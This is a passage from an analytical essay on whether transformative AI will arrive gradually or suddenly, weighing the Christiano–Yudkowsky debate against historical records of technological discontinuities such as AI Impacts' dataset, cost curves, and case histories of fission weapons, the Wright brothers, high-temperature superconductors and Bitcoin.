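Christiano expects a new method to start out worse than the old one and attract heavy investment before overtaking it, and this applies to Technology X too. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. Another gradualist thought that an observer comparing the trends could identify Technology X as the likely winner at least three years before it transformed the world.

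The shift from horses to cars shows how the boundary drawn around a field can change the answer. Breeders had made racehorses considerably faster since the mid-1800s, so an investor who looked only at horses could have correctly forecast further gains and still lost money when cars replaced horses. Christiano said that many bad cars came before the good ones, which gave people time to see the change coming. A critic answered that the bad cars strengthen the case for a sudden change, because a method that performs badly attracts little money and so has more room to improve when the money arrives.

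The room for a sudden change depends on how performance responds to spending. Suppose performance rises with the square root of spending, and a new method receives 1 per cent as much money as the old one and performs a fifth as well. With equal funding, it would perform ten times better, which is twice as well as the old method. The change could then happen as fast as investors can move their money and engineers can spend it. It would surprise customers who compared only the finished products, but not anyone who had compared the two methods at equal spending.

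Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares place the main disagreement near this point. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, they focus on whether early human-level AI will improve mainly because existing systems move up their curves or because new systems arrive on steeper ones. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, responded that she usually uses "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the previous system, not a jump during the training of a single system. The choice of what to compare is therefore another boundary. If a model suddenly learns arithmetic halfway through training, but last year's model could already do arithmetic, that is not a discontinuity in Grace's sense.

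How much warning we get also depends on the stage at which a technology starts to matter. An idea may take years to become a working demonstration, then the best system in a laboratory, then a commercial product. The critic pointed out that a dangerous AI might not need to reach the last stage, since it could do harm without customers, a convenient interface or a regulator's approval.

### Crossing the Atlantic in 1919 and 1957

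Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic as a discontinuity, equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Ships had been the fastest way to cross, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record-holding liner.

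The jump disappears if the field is aircraft. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, about the same as the record average speed for a liner in 1909. Alcock and Brown flew about four times as fast in 1919, at 120 miles an hour, but a steady rise of about 9 per cent a year from the Wright Flyer's speed would have reached that. Their flight was not a speed record for aircraft, since a French racing monoplane had flown at about 127 miles an hour in 1913.

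Range explains the difference. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aircraft became faster every few years, but those gains didn't affect the Atlantic speed record until an aircraft could fly far enough to cross, so the first crossing added them all at once. Grace estimates that if the Wright Flyer had been able to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

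A shipping company might instead have measured how most passengers travelled. Most still crossed by sea until the 1950s, so by that measure very little changed in 1919.

Transatlantic flight was itself a crowded field. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize, and many competitors prepared to fly when the First World War ended. Competition probably made the first crossing happen sooner and would have shortened the winner's lead, but it could not have prevented the jump in crossing speed, because any aeroplane that crossed non-stop in those years would have been much faster than a ship.

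The speed of weapons jumped in the same way in August 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Grace reports that it cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it travels like a thrown stone and its range determines its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees that lands a distance $R$ away moves over the ground at

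$$\sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this gives about 8,000 miles an hour. Aircraft flew at a few hundred, so the first ballistic missile to cross the Atlantic was bound to break the record by a wide margin.

As Grace points out, someone who followed rockets could have foreseen this. Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944 had a range of about 200 miles, which by the same formula means a ground speed of about 2,800 miles an hour. So it was clear more than a decade early that a rocket able to cross an ocean would be far faster than a plane. The date could also be roughly estimated. The Soviet R-5 reached about 750 miles in 1953, and if range had kept growing at the same yearly percentage rate, it would have reached 1,600 miles in about 1958. This estimate uses only two data points, and few people could have made it at the time because the Soviet programme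 was secret.

The United States flew its own missile over intercontinental range about fifteen months after the Soviet test, so an enormous discontinuity gave a single actor a fairly short lead. Warning was possible because engineers knew which trend to follow and how far a missile had to fly. Nobody has identified a comparable threshold for AI, and if Technology X exists, most people do not know which trend to follow either.

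### Choosing a reference class

Philosophers of probability call the general form of this difficulty the reference-class problem. An insurer estimating the chance that a certain 60-year-old woman will die this year can use the death rate among all 60-year-olds, among 60-year-old women, or among 60-year-old women who cycle and have a heart condition. Each class gives a different answer. People in the narrower classes resemble her more closely, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest possible class contains only her.

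Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues that every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions faces some version of this problem, not only those that define probability as a frequency. Hájek proposed treating probability as conditional from the start. The woman has one chance of dying given that she is 60 and another given that she also cycles, and neither is simply "her" chance. He conceded that this does not settle which of the two to act on. Similarly, a forecaster might find that jumps are rare among heavily funded technologies but common among technologies with a threshold, and AI could belong to both classes.

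Forecasters sometimes appeal to the "outside view", which originally meant judging a case by the record of similar cases instead of its own details. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) criticises the looser use of the phrase for many other methods, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. There is good evidence for forecasting from similar cases in some settings, and Kokotajlo's complaint was that using the same name for the other methods gives them undeserved credibility. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method. Someone who says that the outside view favours gradual AI progress may mean that crowded fields have seldom jumped, that AI's test scores have risen smoothly or that most experts expect gradual progress, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

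### Fixing the boundary in advance

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by writing down the boundary before anyone knows the result.

A forecast should name an exact measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, while ships took more than a week. Grace counts this as more than a century of progress in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But for messages longer than about 1,400 words, ships were still faster, so the cable brought no progress. A forecast about "communication across the Atlantic" could be called correct in either case.

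The definition of a field should also say who would pay for an improvement, because that determines which teams and how much money belong to the field. A hospital that wants more accurate readings of its scans will pay for them whether they come from today's AI or from Technology X. Defining the field by its customers therefore keeps people from narrowing it to a single method after a breakthrough.

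The field should include everything those customers would accept as a substitute, even methods that do not work yet. In 1910, a list of ways to cross the Atlantic quickly should have included aeroplanes, although none could make the crossing. Under this rule, if many teams are trying to build transformative AI and a small group suddenly succeeds with Technology X, the result counts against Christiano's claim, because Technology X was already a substitute in a crowded field.

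Finally, the forecast needs a date for counting the teams and an end date. A count made after a breakthrough will include the people who rushed in because of it. A claim about the next few years can be much safer than one about the next few decades. Christiano thought in 2021 that AI would be reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years but unlikely to within five. A new approach that took over in the third year would be evidence against that forecast, though a takeover in the fifteenth would fit it.

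## Evidence from long-run records of technological performance

Historical records can show how often technologies have improved suddenly, if someone decides in advance what to measure. The largest attempt to count these sudden improvements is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020.

### How AI Impacts counted jumps

The researchers collected suspected examples from their own knowledge, online searches and a bounty for suggestions. For each one they chose one or more measures, preferring those with good data. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, the measure was how many pounds of cotton one person could clean of seeds in a day. They then decided whether the earlier record looked linear or exponential, extended that trend, and compared each new data point with it.

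Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The rise of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every discontinuity of more than ten years and called those of 100 years or more "large". It also judged by eye whether each one clearly departed from the earlier trend, and called those that did "robust".

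The choice of trend curve can greatly change how far ahead of its time a technology appears. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's largest warships, which Grace used as a stand-in for all ships, had been growing along a curve that, if extended, would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

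### How often large jumps occurred

The final dataset contains 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology, although the introduction to Grace's summary gives 37. Twenty trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, with 88 such jumps in all. Twelve trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one jump that was both large and robust.

Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the ship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German artillery piece), the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

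Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 per cent a year for each trend. At that rate, a trend followed for 50 years has about a 5 per cent chance of one. The share of trends with such a jump is much higher than 5 per cent because some records cover centuries or even millennia. On average, these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

The yearly rate may be too low for modern technology, since most of the jumps happened after 1800, perhaps because progress sped up or because later records are better. But Grace found no obvious increase in the rate since 1800, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

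Jumps often came with a change in growth rate. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The brightest artificial light, for example, had been getting brighter by about half a per cent a year. After researchers produced very bright argon flashes in 1943, it improved by an average of about 90 per cent a year for the next 65 years. Grace had not checked this pattern carefully, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow. The new growth rate could then matter more than the jump to anyone worried about rivals catching up.

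### Why the rates are upper bounds

AI Impacts mainly studied trends where people expected to find jumps, so the 32 per cent, the 0.1 per cent and the 14 per cent are all probably higher than a random sample of similar trends would give. The group calls its results a loose upper bound.

The bound is loose partly because the researchers followed some trends only briefly, so they may have missed jumps at other times. They also excluded many jumps from the robust group because the earlier trend was too noisy or sparse for them to be sure.

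Poor records can also make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear more than a thousand years ahead of their time, perhaps only because nobody recorded the machines that came between them. Park and Magee argued in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) that missing data could explain the dramatic improvements earlier researchers had reported in fast-moving technologies, and that nobody had shown a statistically reliable jump in performance. Their objection is a good reason to distrust the weaker cases, but missing data cannot explain the jump made by the first nuclear weapons.

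### What the dataset says about crowding

AI Impacts did not record how many teams worked on each trend or how much money they had, but it did classify the trends in a way that bears on effort. A "feature" is a desirable quality that is not close to the whole purpose of the work, such as a ship's size. A "performance" measure roughly captures that purpose, such as how much cotton one person can gin in a day. AI Impacts also separated products that people use from technical quantities such as light intensity.

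| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of over 10 years | Jumps per trend | Large jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends combined. Secondary features also jumped more often than overall performance.

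In the First World War, the Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile. The German army wanted to hit Paris from 75 miles away and frighten its residents, and the altitude was a by-product. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. If so, nobody had been competing to send shells higher, and the record jumped when somebody had a reason to do it, as Christiano's argument predicts for a neglected goal.

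The table is still weak evidence that crowding prevents jumps. If product features and product performance were equally likely to jump, a difference as large as 13 of 16 against 2 of 6 would arise by chance about one time in 20, even if the trends were independent. They are not independent, since several describe the same ships, buildings or ocean crossings. Features may also be easier to measure, which would make their jumps easier to find. And features can jump despite intense competition. Builders in New York were competing over height when the Singer Building of 1908 and the Metropolitan Life Tower of 1909 each came in more than 300 years ahead of the earlier trend.

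The investigation did not test the central claim about crowding, which is that trends jump less when more effort goes directly into improving them. Grace listed this among the open questions.

### A less selective sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid choosing technologies because their progress had jumped, so he took 50 from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24 per cent of the 50 technologies.

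Sempere then discounted this figure. He assumed that a more thorough investigation would confirm about a third of the 12 as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards, leaving 4 of 50, which he rounded to 10 per cent. Excluding printing, the first big jump came on average 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. From this he estimated the yearly chance of a big jump at about 1 per cent for technologies that jump at all, and so about 0.1 per cent for technologies in general. For AI he raised the 10 per cent to about 30 per cent, using his judgement rather than a formal method.

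The one-third discount was a guess, but it can be roughly checked. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made big jumps, and found large, robust jumps in three. Using three sevenths instead of a third would give about 10 per cent before rounding.

Sempere's yearly rate matches the figure from the AI Impacts dataset, which is surprising if that figure is an upper bound. One explanation is that his list of famous technologies is also a selected sample, because inventions that changed the world suddenly are more likely to become famous. Another is that he relied on his own judgement where there were no measurements, and he acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them.

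He also compared broad technologies, which contain several subfields, with narrower ones. Big jumps were equally common in both groups, at 24 per cent. The averaging model would predict fewer in the broad group, but the sample is so small and subjective that this is only weak evidence against the model.

Radar does not fit neatly with a simple rule that crowding prevents sudden jumps. It improved through several versions during the Second World War as governments funded many parallel projects, and Sempere counted the result as a discontinuity. That funding had arrived suddenly, and performance can jump when spending does, even if no single team is responsible.

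### Records of falling costs

Economists and engineers have also recorded the unit cost of products year by year. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered such data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They chose these technologies because the data existed, not because anyone suspected a jump. They then forecast later costs using only the data available at past dates, and measured the errors.

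One study compared several rules for predicting the cost of a technology. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law predicted cost slightly better, but the two were nearly tied. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that when one rule made a large error, the other usually made a similar one.

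The near tie matters here because people often treat total production as a rough measure of accumulated effort. Production grew exponentially in almost every case, so effort and time rose together. The records therefore cannot show whether progress depended on the extra effort, let alone whether effort made it smoother. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) goes further, treating it as known that the level of effort in a field is not important to its rate of progress. If that were right, a bigger crowd would not make more discoveries a year, and the averaging argument would lose its main mechanism.

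Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how unevenly costs changed from year to year in 53 of 66 technologies, keeping only those whose costs were clearly falling. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random surprise. Technologies that improved faster had larger surprises, and the typical surprise was about three quarters of the yearly improvement plus a small constant.

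The table below compares their estimates with the ten-year jumps in the AI Impacts dataset. The third column gives the typical yearly surprise in years of ordinary progress. The last column gives the size of a ten-year jump in standard deviations. If surprises follow a bell curve, a jump of more than about five standard deviations should practically never happen.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical surprise, in years of progress | Ten-year jump, in standard deviations |
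|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.5 | 21 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.6 | 18 |
| DRAM memory chips | 36% | 0.8 | 12 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 1.5 | 7 |
| Aluminium | 2% | 4 | 2.5 |

Computer hardware attracted enormous investment, and its progress in these records was noisy but did not come close to a ten-year jump. Farmer and Lafond also found little evidence that extreme surprises were more common than a bell curve implies. Trends sometimes changed abruptly, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless.

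Part of this smoothness comes from measuring jumps in years of ordinary progress. Halving the cost of transistors equals about 1.4 years of progress, while halving the cost of aluminium equals about 35 years. As in the averaging model, fast-moving crowded fields will therefore seem to have fewer jumps even if their individual advances are no smaller. Measuring in years is useful for judging whether rivals can catch up, but less useful for judging whether an advance is large enough to do harm.

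The cost records have two larger gaps. They begin after a product is on sale, so they cannot show whether it arrived suddenly. A series on transistors, for example, does not cover the change from vacuum tubes to transistors. The records also have no comparison group of neglected technologies. They are good evidence that established, widely produced technologies rarely improve in sudden jumps, but not that crowding is the reason.

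### DeepMind's base-rate claim

In arguing for gradual AI progress, Shah and colleagues claim that large jumps have historically been rare in "highly optimized domains", where people put great effort into improving some variable. They cite the AI Impacts investigation, which they describe as a search for extremely rapid progress on measures that people were optimising for, and conclude that the base rate is low.

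That description does not fit much of the dataset. AI Impacts classed 24 of its 38 trends as product or technical features, which by its definition do not capture the purpose of most work in their area. It did not choose trends by how hard people were trying to improve them. The six product-performance trends fit the claim better, and none had a large jump, but six is a very small sample. Even if 39 per cent of all such trends contained a large jump, about one in 20 samples of six would contain none.

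The claim may be too cautious in one respect. The dataset measures progress over calendar time, so some of its jumps may come from sudden rises in spending. Approximate continuity, as Shah and colleagues use the term, allows such jumps.

The investigation therefore supports the claim that large jumps are uncommon in technology as a whole, but it provides only slight evidence that they are less common where people try hardest. Grace also wrote that the results made her think discontinuities are more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

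### The test that is missing

A proper test would start with a random sample of trends from a list compiled for another purpose. Researchers would fix the boundary of each field and record its number of teams and spending in each year before looking for jumps. They could then check whether jumps were rarer in years that followed heavy investment, after allowing for how fast the trend was already moving. Counting only effort from the years before a jump would leave out the people whom a breakthrough attracts. Because of the reverse causation described earlier, the best cases would be fields that grew crowded for outside reasons.

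If a technology in an uncrowded field has a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump each year, and one in a crowded field has half that chance, researchers would need about 47,000 years of records in each group, or roughly 940 trends of 50 years each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Studying smaller, more frequent advances would be much more practical.

Nobody seems to have fully tested this, but M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, came close in one industry. They used 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues to track 204 capabilities, such as memory chip speed. They counted an advance when the leading products improved by more than about 26 per cent from one observed year to the next.

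The first models predicted advances from each capability's own history. The second set also used 20 facts about the products on sale, including the effective number of manufacturers among the top tenth of products, all measured before the year in question. If competition made large advances much rarer, this information should have helped, but it made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 test years. The main measure of accuracy, the chance that a model ranks a year with an advance above a year without one, fell by about 0.04 on average.

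This is modest evidence against a strong effect of crowding within electronics. The test did not separate competition from the other added facts, and it covered only 262 advances. The number of manufacturers is a crude measure of research effort, but M'Hamdi and Jeong had no data on sales or spending. They also did not compare advances with the earlier trend, so a 26 per cent improvement could be less than a year of progress for one component and a decade for another.

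They also looked closely at 29 of the capabilities. In three-year periods that began with an advance, about 79 per cent of the improvement came in the first year. Progress in a competitive industry can evidently be quite uneven from year to year, although their method exaggerates this somewhat, because a gap in the records can make several years of improvement look like one year's.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, measured effort more directly, by counting attempts. They analysed 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. In all nine, new records came in bursts with long gaps between them. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take.

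In Yin and Wang's data, the variation in the number of records from task to task stayed roughly in proportion to the average as attempts accumulated. If discoveries were independent, the variation would have shrunk relative to the average. This is evidence against independence, though some of the variation may exist because some tasks are easier than others. Yin and Wang measured when records occurred but not how large they were, so a burst of tiny improvements counts for more in their data than one enormous leap.

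Yin and Wang's evidence on secrecy bears on whether a single actor can keep a lead in a crowded field. In a series of programming contests, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the best solutions as when they could not. In data-science contests where the best solutions stayed hidden, the record holder kept setting new records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell steeply as attempts accumulated. Yin and Wang attribute this difference to the leader's access to the best solution, which others must beat without seeing. Record holders may also be better competitors, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. Either way, the leader was still the person most likely to set the next record, despite thousands of rivals.

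## Histories of inventions that arrived suddenly

The history of a single invention often shows how many teams were working on a problem and how far behind the runner-up was, which performance records rarely do. This section covers fission weapons, the aeroplane, high-temperature superconductors and Bitcoin. Yudkowsky used three of these as evidence against Christiano, and the superconductors come from AI Impacts' list of large jumps, so all four are in the debate because they were sudden.

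### Fission weapons

Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. According to the US Department of Energy's official history (2010), university scientists did most of the early American research with money from private foundations, and in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a bomb was unlikely. The federal government's first grant, in early 1940, was $6,000. In the summer of 1941 a British committee concluded that about ten kilograms of a rare form of uranium would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, perhaps within two years. By then Germany had set aside a large part of a Berlin institute for uranium research. At most three countries were making a serious effort, and Britain later merged most of its work into the American effort.

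The hardest task of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, was producing enough uranium or plutonium of the right kind. In May 1942 its scientists had four candidate methods, could not tell which was best, and recommended pushing all four towards production at once. In November they dropped one, the centrifuge, and moved the other three straight to full-scale plants. They had also considered relying only on the method then in the lead, until the chemist James Conant talked them out of it. The laboratories competed keenly, but only the US government would own the result. A field can therefore contain more independent attempts than actors, and competition inside one project does not shorten its lead over outsiders.

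Over roughly a thousand years before nuclear weapons, the best explosives improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, as Grace reports. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and at more than 3,000 years under other ways of drawing the trend.

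The first nuclear weapons brought an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram and a large one per aircraft, but probably none per dollar of explosive. AI Impacts estimated, in 2014 dollars, that a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. Getting the same energy from one additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or about $111,000 with development costs included. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the bomb casing. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, pointed out that an atomic bomb needed only one aeroplane, while the equivalent load of ordinary bombs needed many. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated in 1946 that doing the same damage to Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken about 210 B-29 bombers.

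Fission weapons depend on reaching a threshold, a self-sustaining chain reaction. Yudkowsky remarked that people built a pile of uranium and graphite that could almost sustain a reaction one hour before they built one that could. Insiders had much more than an hour's warning. In September 1941 Fermi's group estimated that even an infinitely large pile of its current design would have a multiplication factor of only about 0.87, below the 1 needed to sustain a reaction. Purer materials and better layouts raised the figure over the next fifteen months, until a pile in Chicago sustained a reaction on 2 December 1942, at a power of half a watt.

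Building a weapon after crossing the threshold took another two and a half years and nearly all of the money. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, found that about 80 per cent of spending went on producing the nuclear material and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

The threshold alone does not explain the size of the jump either. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, noted that nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, so even a crude nuclear weapon would be far more powerful than TNT. She added that a feeble one was "basically out", because too little material gives no explosion. A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the American Davy Crockett, which yielded about ten tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms,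 so it was still about 400 times as powerful as TNT by weight.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Spies had given it the American design, so the American lead would probably have been longer without them. Wellerstein thinks Germany was never close to a bomb. Its scientists were not far behind in their understanding, but the country never began the industrial programme needed to build one.

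### The Wright brothers

Wilbur and Orville Wright had few rivals, but some of them had much more money. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, was the best funded in America. His unmanned steam-powered model had flown more than half a mile in 1896. The War Department gave him $50,000 to build a version that could carry a person, and the Smithsonian added about $20,000. Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River twice, in October and December 1903. Nine days after the second failure, the Wrights flew at Kitty Hawk. Orville later put the cost of their machine and experiments at less than $1,000.

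Langley concentrated on power, and his engine produced about 52 horsepower to the Wrights' 12, but the Wrights thought the main difficulty was controlling the machine in the air. They tested a way of twisting the wings on a kite in 1899, built three gliders, and measured about 200 small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel after published figures proved unreliable. Their 1902 glider already had the control system they later used in their powered machine. Yudkowsky lists the brothers' focus on stability, along with the wind tunnel, as an example of a decisive insight. "Control" is more accurate than "stability", since they accepted an unstable machine that the pilot had to balance constantly, as a cyclist does.

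The size of the jump is hard to state because there were no earlier controlled, powered flights to compare with. The longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet, barely more than the longest glides that the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made down hillsides in the 1890s. The large improvement came over the next two years, and in October 1905 Wilbur Wright flew about 24 miles. The Wrights' gliders were worse versions of the airplane in Christiano's sense, but nobody would have paid for them.

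Alberto Santos-Dumont made a short powered flight near Paris in late 1906, almost three years after the Wright brothers first flew at Kitty Hawk. Rivals also took about three years to match the Wrights' 24-mile flight of 1905. The Wrights protected their lead by not flying between October 1905 and May 1908, while they looked for buyers. Wilbur flew in public in France in August 1908, and European builders quickly saw how much they had neglected control. At the Reims air meeting a year later, other makers' aircraft won the main prizes for speed and distance.

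The aeroplane had no noticeable effect on world output for decades. In 1908 the US Army agreed to pay $25,000 for one. The first scheduled airline, in Florida in 1914, carried one passenger at a time and closed after about four months. A three-year lead in a technology that still has few uses gives little advantage, and the Wrights did not come to dominate aviation.

### High-temperature superconductors

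A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists had been looking for materials that work at higher temperatures since 1911, and the field had many laboratories. The record rose slowly to about 23 kelvin (23 degrees above absolute zero) by 1973, then stayed there for thirteen years. Many physicists thought the standard theory ruled out anything above about 30 kelvin.

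In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, using ordinary equipment at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 35 kelvin in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen. Superconductivity research was fairly crowded, but few people in the field were testing ceramics, most of which do not conduct electricity at all. French chemists had already made the material but had not cooled it far enough to notice that it was superconducting.

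By the end of 1986, groups in Tokyo, Houston, Beijing and New Jersey were working on similar ceramics, and the temperature record rose to about 40 kelvin, then to just over 50 under high pressure. Early in 1987, groups in Alabama and Houston reached 93 kelvin by replacing one element with yttrium. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts the 1986 result as a jump equal to 26 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the 1987 result as one equal to 140 years. The yearly rate of progress also rose from 0.41 kelvin to 5.7.

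The larger jump came after the field had become crowded. Worse versions came first, as Christiano would expect, but only weeks or months earlier, which is closer to Yudkowsky's point that "before" can be very short.

The winning group, led by Paul Chu in Houston, had hardly any lead. A group in Beijing announced a similar material in late February 1987, before the Houston paper appeared in print on 2 March, and several American and Japanese groups reported the same within weeks. The Houston manuscript had named ytterbium instead of yttrium, which Chu called a typing error and corrected shortly before publication. Some rivals suspected a deliberate trick, but even that could have gained him only a few weeks.

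No known threshold in the research explains the jump to 93 kelvin; the material simply had that property. The jump did cross a threshold in usefulness, because superconductors that work above 77 kelvin can be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier ones needed.

### Bitcoin

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank or company behind it. The basic difficulty with digital money is that anyone can copy a file and try to spend it twice. Several people had worked on this before Bitcoin. David Chaum's company DigiCash relied on banks to check each payment, and it went bankrupt in 1998. Adam Back's Hashcash (1997) required a small amount of computation to send an email, to discourage spam. Wei Dai proposed b-money and Nick Szabo proposed bit gold, both currencies without a central issuer, but nobody built either. Hal Finney ran a system in 2004, but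 its users had to rely on a single server.

Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published a design for Bitcoin in October 2008, citing Hashcash and b-money, and released the software in January 2009. Computers on the network compete to solve puzzles that take a lot of computing work, and the winner adds the next batch of payments to a public record. Everyone accepts the record with the most work behind it, so undoing an old payment requires redoing all the work since then. Nakamoto apparently had no significant staff or budget.

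Yudkowsky's claim that Bitcoin had no earlier near-copy with a tenth of its transactions is true of currencies without a central operator. But it compares precursors with Bitcoin after it had succeeded, and Bitcoin was not successful at first. The first known purchase of goods with bitcoin, two pizzas for 10,000 bitcoins, came in May 2010. E-gold, a centrally run digital currency backed by gold, was handling more than $2 billion of payments a year around 2006. If the field is digital money, Bitcoin started far behind existing methods and overtook some of them over several years, which is the gradualist pattern. If the field is money without an operator, there is no earlier progress against which to measure Bitcoin's jump in years.

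Yudkowsky's better argument, made in his exchange with Christiano, is that a slightly improved e-gold would not have been enough. He argued that regulation blocks small improvements, so only those large enough to get around it succeed. American prosecutors charged e-gold's operators in 2007, and the operators pleaded guilty the next year. A currency that is 90 per cent decentralised still has operators who can be arrested. On this account, Bitcoin crossed a legal threshold, although its technical parts were mostly old.

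Bitcoin's code was public, so others could copy it, and the first notable copies appeared in 2011. None has overtaken Bitcoin, because a currency is more useful when more people accept it. Nakamoto had stopped posting in public by the end of 2010, so the lead belongs to a network with no owner.

### The four cases side by side

| Case | Teams beforehand | Spending | Jump | Gap to next team | Threshold |
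|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission weapons | Up to three countries | $2.2 billion, from almost nothing | About 7,000 years, per kilogram | Four years | Chain reaction |
| Aeroplane | A few experimenters | Under $1,000; Langley about $70,000 | No earlier trend | About three years | Enough lift and control to stay up |
| Superconductors | Many, but few on ceramics | Small | 26 years, then 140 | Weeks, for the larger jump | Only in usefulness, at 77 kelvin |
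| Bitcoin | A handful | Mostly one person's time | No earlier trend | About two years, by copying | No operator to shut down |

Before each breakthrough except the superconductor jump to 93 kelvin, which happened during a rush, few people were working on the approach that succeeded, although the surrounding field was sometimes large. The size of a jump was a poor predictor of how long the lead lasted. The superconductor jump was equal to more than a century of progress but gave its discoverers a lead of only a few weeks, while the Wrights stayed ahead for years after a flight shorter than a city block. Secrecy and the difficulty of imitation seem to have mattered more. Other laboratories could make the new ceramic in days once they knew the ingredients, but nobody could quickly copy the plants that made bomb material.

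### Sudden rises in spending

A surge in spending can make a technology improve suddenly even if nobody has a remarkable idea. Suppose a technology's performance doubles whenever the total money ever spent on it doubles. A few enthusiasts have spent $1 million a year on it for 20 years, or $20 million in all. A government then spends $1.26 billion in a single year, which raises both total spending and performance 64-fold. At the old rate of spending, that improvement would have taken 1,260 years. A graph of performance over time would show a large discontinuity, even though performance rose in proportion to total spending throughout.

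Spending on the Manhattan Project rose steeply. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, reports an original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and an actual cost of $2.2 billion by 1946, about fifteen times as much. Grace converts the actual cost to about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. At its peak, the project used 0.4 per cent of the American economy's output in a year. The project was secret, and the leaders of Congress approved practically unlimited funds for it in 1944 without knowing its purpose. Few rivals could have matched this spending, especially during a war, so the increase helped to create the project's lead as well as its sudden advance.

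The atomic bomb is not a very good example of smooth returns on spending, though. Grace argued that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on weapons each year, they would still have jumped from no nuclear weapons to very powerful ones. She attributed the size of the jump to physics and thought spending mainly affected when it happened.

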